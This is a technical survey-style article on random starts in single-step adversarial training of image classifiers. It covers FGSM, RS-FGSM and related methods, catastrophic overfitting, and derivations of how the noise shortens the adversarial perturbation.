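# Random starts in single-step adversarial training, and whether the noise cancels the adversarial perturbation

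## Single-step attacks, adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training makes neural networks, mostly image classifiers, resistant to small malicious changes in their inputs. The training program attacks each image and then trains the network on the attacked version. A thorough attack needs many gradient computations per image, which makes training slow, so since 2020 many papers have studied a faster version that uses a single gradient step. Many of these single-step methods add random noise to the image before the step. Some of that noise points against the step, which weakens the attack, and researchers disagree over whether this harms the training or prevents it from failing.

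Such a network has to withstand adversarial examples, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as inputs with a small but deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In their best-known demonstration, they changed GoogLeNet's answer for an image by shifting every pixel value by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record.

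A perturbation usually counts as small if it changes no coordinate of the input by more than a perturbation budget, ε, where a coordinate is one colour value of one pixel. For a perturbation δ, this condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which describes a box around the clean image. Most of the experiments here use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so an attacker may move all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full amount at once.

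### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form in which nearly everyone now states it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and ℓ for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimization is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation of that image will fool the network, even one from an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

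The guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which is NP-hard to compute for a neural network. In practice, an attack finds an approximate maximiser, and the program updates the weights as if x + δ were an ordinary training image. Mądry and colleagues justify this update by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the outer problem. They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions fail for real networks, because the loss has kinks and attacks find only approximate maxima. They rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. The result of training therefore depends on how closely the attack approximates the maximum.

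### One gradient step, or several

The cheapest approximation is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as linear. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Close to x,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each term of the sum involves one coordinate, and the budget too limits each coordinate separately, so one can maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ lies at the end of its range that matches the sign of gᵢ. Hence

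$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\big),$$

and the loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|. If the loss really is linear over the box, no other allowed perturbation does better. Logistic regression is such a case for practical purposes, since its loss is an increasing function of a linear score. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error of a logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%.

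The formula also shows why random noise cannot replace an attack. If the gradient's d coordinates have average magnitude m, the FGSM gain is εmd, which grows with the input dimension even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. With zero-mean noise, the terms gᵢδᵢ cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two as training methods on handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples without adversarial training, 17.9% after training on FGSM examples, and 90.4% after training on uniform noise within the same limit ε.

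FGSM relies on the loss being locally linear, meaning that the gradient hardly changes inside the box, so the signs computed at the clean image still hold at the far corner. The loss of a deep network is not linear, and its curvature can make FGSM miss the worst point. Suppose that along some direction the loss rises by aδ − aδ²/ε, with a > 0, when the image moves a distance δ. The slope at the clean image is positive, so FGSM moves the full distance ε, where the increase in loss is zero, and misses the maximum at ε/2.

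Most modern image networks are piecewise linear, so their curvature comes from kinks at the boundaries between linear regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that clean images and their FGSM counterparts lie in different linear regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM thus tends to perturb images in a direction where its assumption of linearity is comparatively poor. This does little harm when ε is small enough. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to give results close to those of a stronger attack.

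That stronger attack is Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta,y;\theta))\big)$$

The step size is α, and clipping moves any coordinate outside the box back to its edge. In the curved example above, steps of ε/4 would climb to the halfway point and stay there. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD comes near the true maximum. They acknowledge that an isolated, much worse perturbation could still exist, but the result makes PGD a reasonable stand-in for the maximum.

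PGD training takes more computation than FGSM training. The difference can be counted in passes, where one pass runs forwards through the network and back again to obtain gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch of images. FGSM training needs two, the first for the attack and the second for updating the weights. Training with N steps of PGD needs N + 1, so the seven-step recipe needs eight. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) timed both methods on CIFAR-10 with the same engineering speed-ups. Seven-step PGD training took 68.8 minutes and plain FGSM training took about 12. Under a strong PGD attack, the PGD-trained network classified 50.69% of test images correctly, compared with 0.00% for the FGSM-trained network.

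### The collapse

A network that finishes training with zero accuracy under attack may have been robust earlier. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training early, the network kept 38.86% accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean images was only 71.14%, compared with 85.18% after the full run. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but remains robust to the single-step attack used in training.

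In one such run, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and measured it on test images throughout training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that point, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the longer one. The network also lost local linearity in the same epoch, as input gradients at a clean image and at a random nearby point went from almost parallel to almost perpendicular.

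Catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep network. The same paper reports it at ε = 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify pixel-level noise, and setting it to zero restored most of the network's local linearity. The researchers could not find such a filter in the ResNet, so a single filter can be enough to cause the collapse in a small network, but the cause in larger ones remains open.

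Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the shape of the loss after the collapse. They attacked a network trained at a fixed budget, using FGSM steps of other lengths. In their example at 8/255, accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. The misclassified images lie between the clean image and the point the training attack reaches, much as in the one-dimensional example. Accuracy under FGSM can even exceed accuracy on clean images, because the step may move the image to a point with lower loss.

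Catastrophic overfitting looks instantaneous in logs recorded once per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network every 100 batches, and in one rerun every 25. The collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs with different random seeds, and the steep part took about 75 batches. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, 100 batches apart, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same interval, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the collapse.

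There is a short warning before catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's runs, the direction of the training attack began to diverge from the PGD direction 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Teymourian and colleagues used a different measure of gradient agreement, which first dropped about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Because the set-ups differ, the two figures can hardly be compared in detail.

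By the end of the collapse, the training attack still moves every pixel by the full budget but barely makes the image harder to classify, so the network is in effect training on clean data. That would account for the rise in clean accuracy, and it helps explain why further training does not restore robustness. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust through the collapse, to the collapsed weights. Along such paths the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% either way, while PGD accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. A loss that flat gives gradient descent little push back toward the robust weights. Pan acknowledges that the wider theory of drifting weights is informal. Resetting a plain FGSM run to its average weights did not cure the overfitting, because the average drifts too in such runs.

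A collapsed network can regain its robustness if it is trained on a better attack, one that can still find the images on which the network fails. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes FGSM training without a random start that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse appeared. The network lost its robustness several times, regained it each time, and finished robust.

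### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Any single attack gives only an upper bound on it, because a stronger attack might succeed where that one failed. The choice of attack matters even for networks that have not collapsed. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. For a collapsed network, the single-step figure is useless, and a short multi-step attack may be no better. Pan measured 86% under three steps of 2/255 on a network whose accuracy collapsed under ten steps. Three such steps change a pixel value by at most 6/255, a distance at which the network that Teymourian and colleagues examined also appeared robust.

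Research on single-step training has therefore settled on two more demanding tests, PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack. PGD-50-10 runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all ten runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied it to 1,000 test images per network. That sample size alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 45%, so small differences between single networks deserve little weight. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the nearest misclassified point, and the last searches at random without using gradients, which makes it useful against networks whose gradients are misleading.

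AutoAttack usually gives somewhat lower accuracy than PGD-50-10. At ε = 8/255, the difference was 2.3 and 3.0 points for two of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks that had not collapsed. The difference can be far larger for collapsed networks. One of Pan's collapsed networks, trained with a more elaborate single-step method, had 92.6% clean accuracy, 25.6% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. A respectable PGD score combined with unusually high clean accuracy is therefore enough reason to run AutoAttack as well.

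Robust overfitting is a different failure that often appears in the same training curves. Accuracy under attack falls gradually on test images but stays high on training images. This also happens in multi-step training. Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on both training and test images within an epoch. Pan counts an event as catastrophic when ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, with FGSM accuracy still above 30%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that robust overfitting can occur without catastrophic overfitting. An added penalty prevented the collapse in FGSM training runs of up to 200 epochs, but the longer runs still ended slightly less robust on test images than the 30-epoch run.

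## Three ways to add noise before the gradient step

Plain FGSM computes its gradient at the clean image. A random start first adds noise η to the image, so the gradient comes from a nearby point instead. Single-step methods differ in how they draw the noise, how far they step afterwards and whether they clip the result. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, put these choices into one formula:

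$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,\,y;\,\theta)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and ψ either clips each coordinate to [−ε, ε] or leaves it unchanged. Setting η to zero and α to ε gives FGSM.

| Method | Noise η in each coordinate | Step size α | Clipping around the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | unnecessary |
| R+FGSM | +(ε − α) or −(ε − α), at random | below ε, typically ε/2 | unnecessary |
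| RS-FGSM | uniform between −ε and ε | ε or 1.25ε | yes |
| N-FGSM | uniform between −k and k, by default k = 2ε | by default ε | no |
| Random-sign start | +ε/2 or −ε/2, at random | ε | yes |

R+FGSM splits the budget ε between noise and a gradient step. It chooses the sign of the noise at random for each coordinate, then moves the coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The two parts never add up to more than ε, so clipping is unnecessary. With α = ε/2, a coordinate ends at the edge of the box if the noise and gradient have the same sign, and returns to its clean value if they have opposite signs.

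RS-FGSM lets the noise use the whole budget and the step use at least as much again, then clips the sum.

N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop or flip. The noisy image replaces the clean one as the attack's starting point, so de Jorge and colleagues saw no reason to clip around the clean image or to keep the noise within ε. With their default settings and ε = 8/255, a coordinate can end as far as 24/255 from its clean value. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier had already proposed an unclipped variant with almost the same name, NFGSM, in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020), but with noise only up to ε. They used it only for training, because a perturbation beyond the budget might change what a person sees in the image.

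The random-sign start combines features of R+FGSM and RS-FGSM. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) kept the random-sign noise at ε/2 for CIFAR-10, but followed it with a full step of ε and clipped the sum. A coordinate whose noise opposes the step therefore ends at ε/2, instead of at zero as in R+FGSM. They expected a stronger attack because most perturbations lie farther from the clean image than those of R+FGSM. Pan uses the same start and credits it to NuAT, an earlier single-step method.

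One can also choose the noise for several copies of an image jointly. *Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) attacks m copies of each image at once. It divides the range of every coordinate into m equal slices and gives each copy a different slice, which keeps the starting points from clustering as independent draws sometimes do.

### RS-FGSM line by line

For each batch of training images, RS-FGSM runs through five operations:

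1. For every coordinate, draw a number uniformly between −ε and ε. These numbers form η.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image x + η and keep only its signs.
3. Multiply the signs by α and add them to η.
4. Clip each coordinate of the sum to the range from −ε to ε. The result is δ.
5. Update the weights as if x + δ were an ordinary training image.

Line 2 computes the gradient at the noisy image, but the box in line 4 is centred on the clean image. In an example with ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the gradient is positive in two coordinates. If the noise in the first is +3/255, the noise and the step add up to 13/255, which clipping reduces to 8/255. If the noise in the second is −5/255, they add up to 5/255, which clipping leaves unchanged. The second coordinate ends short of the edge of the box because half of its step cancelled the noise.

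A box around the noisy image would instead shorten both steps to 8/255 and leave the noise intact, so the two coordinates would end at 11/255 and 3/255. This happens in Schwinn and colleagues' unclipped variant.

Drawing noise requires no gradient, so RS-FGSM takes two passes per batch, the same as plain FGSM. It is also PGD with a uniformly random starting point in the box and a single large step.

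### Why the random step came first

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) introduced the random step in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to attack networks that had already gone through single-step adversarial training. They argued that such training can reach a low training loss in two ways. The network may become robust to every allowed perturbation, or its loss may become so curved around the images that a single gradient step no longer finds the harmful perturbations. The second outcome closely resembles catastrophic overfitting.

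They found signs of the second outcome in an Inception v3 network that two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had earlier trained with Samy Bengio on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. On 1,000 test images, the loss under this attack was 19% of the loss under an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The average gradient norm was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the gradients had not vanished, but they pointed in unhelpful directions.

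Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature very close to the image, with the broader slope visible only farther out. Suppose that along one coordinate the loss dips within 1/255 of the clean value and rises steadily beyond that. The gradient at the clean value points away from the rise, so FGSM moves the wrong way. A gradient computed 4/255 further along points up the slope. R+FGSM therefore uses part of the perturbation budget on a random step to leave the sharply curved region before it computes a gradient. The random step made the attack stronger in Tramèr and colleagues' tests.

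A better starting point for the gradient did not make R+FGSM a good attack to train on, because a network could still fit that particular attack. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs on R+FGSM examples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

### The revival of the random start for training

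Wong and colleagues got the idea for the random start from "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019. Free training processes the same batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It then carries the perturbation over to the next batch. Each of its attack steps is an FGSM step of size ε, yet networks trained this way withstood PGD. A perturbation made for one batch of images has no obvious relevance to the next, so Wong and colleagues guessed that it helped simply because it was nonzero.

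The experiments used CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with an 18-layer ResNet, 30 epochs of training and three random seeds per setting. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the PGD-50-10 attack.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
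| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

With the step size held at 8/255, each non-zero start prevented the collapse. The two differ by less than two points, too little to rank them on three seeds. Wong and colleagues concluded that a non-zero start, whatever its exact form, was the main reason for the success.

Wong and colleagues also claimed that FGSM training with a random start was as effective as PGD training. Their best result on CIFAR-10, 46.06%, is close to the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published, although the earlier result came from a different network and a weaker test attack. It is also close to the 46.18% from free training with the same engineering speed-ups. But seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% in Wong and colleagues' own set-up, 4.6 points higher, so "comparable" would have been a fairer description than "as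 effective" on CIFAR-10.

The evidence from MNIST is stronger because it comes from formal verification, which proves that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, so misleading gradients cannot inflate the result. Two small networks were trained at ε = 0.3, one with RS-FGSM and one with 40-step PGD. Their exact verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 96.8% for RS-FGSM and 96.7% for PGD.

Another MNIST experiment changed R+FGSM into RS-FGSM one piece at a time, with ten seeds for each combination:

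| Noise | Step size | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs at 0.15 | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| Random signs at 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform up to 0.30 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform up to 0.30 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

Changing the noise helped far more than lengthening the step, and a longer step helped only with uniform noise. With random signs, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed. The second row uses a random-sign start at half the budget followed by a full step. Sriramanan and colleagues and Pan later used the same combination successfully on CIFAR-10. Their methods add penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together, and these penalties may make the start safe. For MNIST itself, Sriramanan and colleagues chose random signs at the full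 ε.

Wong and colleagues attributed the pattern to the range of perturbations used in training. FGSM changes every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down, and R+FGSM with equal parts changes each one by ε or not at all. A network might therefore learn to resist only those values and remain vulnerable to the ones in between. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network produced many changes of intermediate size, while attacks on one that had not collapsed mostly changed coordinates by the full ε. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples should span the whole allowed region.

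Their own result for the previous-batch start suggests that variety in the size of the changes is not the whole explanation. If the chain of perturbations begins at zero, as it does in free training, the first step moves every coordinate to ε or −ε. The next step moves it back to zero or past the edge, where clipping returns it to ε or −ε. Steps of size ε therefore keep producing the same three values as R+FGSM, yet this start reached 42.37%.

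### The step size

A step of α = ε from a random point usually leaves some coordinates inside the box, so the attack looks weak. Wong and colleagues therefore tried step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy rose with step size up to 10/255, or 1.25ε, and they used this ratio in most of their other experiments. Training with any step size above 11/255 ended at 0% robust accuracy. Early stopping recovered part of the robustness, giving 40.38% robust accuracy at 16/255, but clean accuracy was then only 70.93%.

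The largest step in the sweep, 2ε, removes almost all of the random start's effect. The noise in each coordinate is at least −ε, so adding 2ε brings it to ε or above, and clipping then sets it to exactly ε. The result is an ordinary FGSM perturbation, except that its signs come from the gradient at a noisy point. To prevent the collapse, some of the noise therefore has to remain in the perturbation that the network trains on, because computing the gradient at a noisy point is not enough.

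Training collapsed even when some coordinates did not reach the edge. With uniform noise, a step of size α moves a fraction α/(2ε) of the coordinates to the edge, for any α up to 2ε. That fraction is 50% for a step of 8/255, 62.5% for the recommended 10/255, and 75% for 12/255, where training failed and the network lost its robustness.

### Training times

The paper drew much of its attention because its method was fast. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. Earlier papers had reported similar accuracy after ten hours of free training or 80 hours of PGD training. On ImageNet, with ε = 2/255 and four such cards, RS-FGSM reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, compared with about 50 hours for free training.

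The random start accounts for only a small part of these savings. Wong and colleagues also used lower-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which reduces the number of epochs from hundreds to tens by rising from zero to a maximum and then falling back. With the same changes, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 17.5 minutes and free training in 17.4, compared with 6.3 for RS-FGSM. The single-step attack itself therefore made training about 2.8 times as fast.

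### How the claim has held up

Later work narrowed the 2020 claim that a random start is enough. De Jorge and colleagues used the settings that Wong and colleagues recommend, and RS-FGSM collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The step size is so close to the point of failure that small differences in set-up may explain the conflicting results. Schwinn and colleagues called the claim misleading. In their experiments, networks trained with RS-FGSM often resisted PGD only because their gradients had become uninformative, and an attack that did not use gradients succeeded against them.

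Sriramanan and colleagues report more favorable results for the method on CIFAR-10. With the same ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% after plain FGSM training, 33.16% after R+FGSM, 43.12% after RS-FGSM and 44.57% after PGD training. With a much larger network, the accuracy of their own method rose by about three points, but that of RS-FGSM barely changed, at 43.14%, which they attribute to catastrophic overfitting.

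In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained each for 100 epochs with three seeds. On CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM reached 43.09% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM, 44.33% for PGD training and 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. PGD training with averaged weights is the fairest comparison because the single-step runs also averaged their weights. Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which is usually from before a collapse.

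RS-FGSM also varied far more between seeds than most of the other methods, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM. Runs that collapsed at different times would produce such a spread. But RS-FGSM took only about 27% as long as PGD training.

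## What it means for the noise to cancel the step

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, say that the RS-FGSM attack is weak because its noise and gradient step partly cancel each other out. "Cancel" can mean that the noise opposes the step in some coordinates, that the image moves less far in the direction that raises the loss, or that the whole perturbation shrinks. These effects often occur together, but a method can have one without the others.

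The noise ηᵢ and the final displacement δᵢ at each coordinate i can both be measured along the direction of the step. Let sᵢ be the sign of the gradient at the noisy image, either +1 or −1. Then zᵢ = sᵢηᵢ is the noise in the direction of the step, and uᵢ = sᵢδᵢ is the final displacement in that direction. The noise opposes the step wherever zᵢ is negative.

The mean displacement along the gradient sign is the average of uᵢ over all coordinates. Plain FGSM moves every coordinate by the full budget, so its mean displacement is ε. The mean displacement matters most for the attack's strength, because under the linear approximation the loss rises by Σ|gᵢ|uᵢ. If the displacements are unrelated to the gradient magnitudes, a mean displacement of 0.75ε raises the loss by three quarters as much as FGSM.

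The size of a perturbation δ doesn't depend on its direction. It can be the mean absolute change (the average of |δᵢ|) or the root mean square (the square root of the average of δᵢ²). The root mean square times √d is the perturbation's Euclidean length, where d is the number of dimensions. Size matters because the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of this length.

We can learn little about a method just from the fact that its noise opposes the step. R+FGSM, RS-FGSM, N-FGSM and the random-sign start all draw noise symmetrically around zero. If the gradient signs do not depend on the noise, the noise opposes the step in half the coordinates under each method, although the methods' displacements and sizes differ widely.

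### Four pixels

In an example with four coordinates, all gradient signs are positive, ε = 8 and α = 10, in units of 1/255. The noise values, in the same units, are −6, −2, 2 and 6, which average to zero.

| Coordinate | Noise | Noise plus step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Mean | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Root mean square | 4.5 | 11.0 | 7.2 |

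Before clipping, the mean displacement is 10, the same as the step length. The noise reduces the displacement of two coordinates and increases that of two others by the same total, so zero-mean noise doesn't change the average. Clipping then cuts the 12 and the 16 to 8 but leaves the 4 unchanged, which removes the increases from the noise but not the reductions.

Clipping lowers the mean by 3. Without noise, it would still lower the mean by 2, because it would cut each step from 10 to 8. The noise accounts for the other 1, all of it from the first coordinate, which ends 4 short of the edge.

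In the second coordinate, the noise of −2 opposes the step, but the perturbation still reaches the full budget because the step is 2 longer than the budget. With a step of 8, that coordinate would end at 6, and the four clipped values would be 2, 6, 8 and 8, with a mean of 6. A longer step therefore recovers some of the lost displacement, even though the noise opposes the step in just as many coordinates.

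### The mean displacement of RS-FGSM

The same reasoning gives a formula for uniform noise. Write a = α/ε for the step size relative to the budget, with a between 0 and 2. Assume that the gradient sign in a coordinate does not depend on the noise in that coordinate. Then zᵢ is uniform between −ε and ε, whichever sign the gradient has, and

$$u_i = \min(\varepsilon,\; z_i + \alpha).$$

The lower limit of the box never matters, because zᵢ + α cannot fall below −ε.

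A coordinate ends short of the edge when zᵢ is less than ε − α. The values of zᵢ that satisfy this condition form an interval of length 2ε − α within a total range of 2ε, so the share of coordinates that end short is 1 − a/2. Their shortfalls spread evenly from 0 to 2ε − α, with an average of ε(1 − a/2). Multiplying the share by the average shortfall gives a mean loss of ε(1 − a/2)² over all coordinates, and hence

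$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = \varepsilon - \varepsilon\Big(1-\frac{a}{2}\Big)^2 = \varepsilon\Big(a - \frac{a^2}{4}\Big).$$

This formula is our own calculation from the definition of RS-FGSM. At ε = 8/255, it gives an average of 6/255 for a step of 8/255 and 6.875/255 for a step of 10/255, the same averages that Zhao and colleagues measured.

The term a is the average displacement without clipping, and a²/4 is the average amount that clipping removes. At the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, a = 1.25, clipping removes about 3.1/255 from a step of 10/255. The remaining displacement is 1.125/255 less than the 8/255 that plain FGSM moves, a shortfall of 14% of the budget. With a step of exactly ε, the shortfall is 25%.

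As the step gets longer, each further increase adds less to the mean displacement, because only coordinates still short of the edge can move farther. The mean displacement grows at a rate of 1 − a/2 per unit of step, so at a = 1.25, lengthening the step by 1/255 adds only about 0.375/255.

### The size of RS-FGSM perturbations

When the step is at least ε, the noise never exceeds it, so no coordinate ends up moved against the gradient sign and the mean absolute change equals the mean displacement. With a shorter step, some coordinates do end up moved against the gradient sign. They reduce the mean displacement but still add to the mean absolute change, which by a similar calculation is ε(1/2 + a²/4) when a is at most 1.

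Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked out the root mean square in Lemma 1 of their paper, on which they based their argument that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. For a step size between 0 and 2ε, the lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon\,\sqrt{-\frac{a^3}{6}+\frac{a^2}{2}+\frac{1}{3}}.$$

The inequality holds because the average of a quantity never exceeds its root mean square. For the equality, one averages the square of the clipped displacement over uniform noise. Before clipping, zᵢ + α is uniform between α − ε and α + ε. Clipping moves every value above ε to ε, and these values make up a length α of the total range 2ε. Hence

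$$\mathbb{E}[u_i^2] = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\left(\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} x^2\,dx + \alpha\varepsilon^2\right) = \varepsilon^2\left(-\frac{a^3}{6}+\frac{a^2}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right).$$

At a = 1.25 the root mean square is about 0.89ε, or 7.1/255 when ε = 8/255. In high dimensions the inequality is nearly an equality because the Euclidean length hardly varies from draw to draw. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, the calculated variation is about 0.4% at this step size, assuming independent noise. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed the near-equality by averaging over 1,000 random draws.

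The table gives each quantity at ε = 8/255, in units of 1/255. The root mean squares come from Lemma 1, and the other columns come from the calculated formulas.

| Step size | Share of coordinates at the edge | Mean displacement | Mean absolute change | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise only) | 0% | 0 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 25% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 50% | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 62.5% | 6.875 | 6.875 | 7.1 |
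| 12 | 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 100% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Noise without a step is more than half the size of an FGSM perturbation, but its mean displacement is zero, so size alone is a poor guide to the strength of the attack. As the step grows, the columns converge because the final perturbation contains less of the noise. The root mean square exceeds the mean displacement only when the displacement varies between coordinates. The standard deviation of the displacement is 2.6/255 at a step of 8/255 and 1.8/255 at a step of 10/255.

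At a = 2 the variation is zero, and both formulas give ε, the value for plain FGSM, because a step of 2ε removes the noise from the final perturbation. The noise then affects only the gradient signs.

Both formulas ignore a second round of clipping that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. A coordinate with a clean value of 252 can rise by only 3, even if the budget allows more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion leave this clipping out of the lemma for simplicity. It also affects FGSM, and it reduces the perturbation most in images with many pixels near pure black or pure white.

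### The other noisy methods

The same measures apply to the other ways of adding noise, and the next table gives them in multiples of ε. Except for the root mean squares for RS-FGSM, the values are calculated from the definitions, again assuming that the gradient signs do not depend on the noise.

| Method | Final displacement of a coordinate | Mean displacement | Mean absolute change | Root mean square |
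|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R+FGSM, even split | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Random-sign start, step ε | 0.5 or 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| RS-FGSM, step ε | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| RS-FGSM, step 1.25ε | 0.25 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| N-FGSM, default settings | −1 to 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| N-FGSM's noise and step, then clipping | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

R+FGSM with an even split is the most literal case of cancellation, because every coordinate where the noise opposes the step returns exactly to its clean value. The noise does not lower the mean displacement, however, because it adds to the step in the other coordinates and R+FGSM needs no clipping, which would remove some of that gain. The mean is 0.5ε because the gradient step is 0.5ε long. A gradient step of that length without noise would give the same mean displacement but a smaller root mean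 square, 0.5ε instead of 0.71ε.

With the random-sign start, clipping reduces the mean displacement to 0.75ε. Coordinates where the noise opposes the step end at ε/2, and clipping cuts the others from 1.5ε to ε. RS-FGSM with a full step has the same mean but a slightly higher root mean square, because its displacements vary more.

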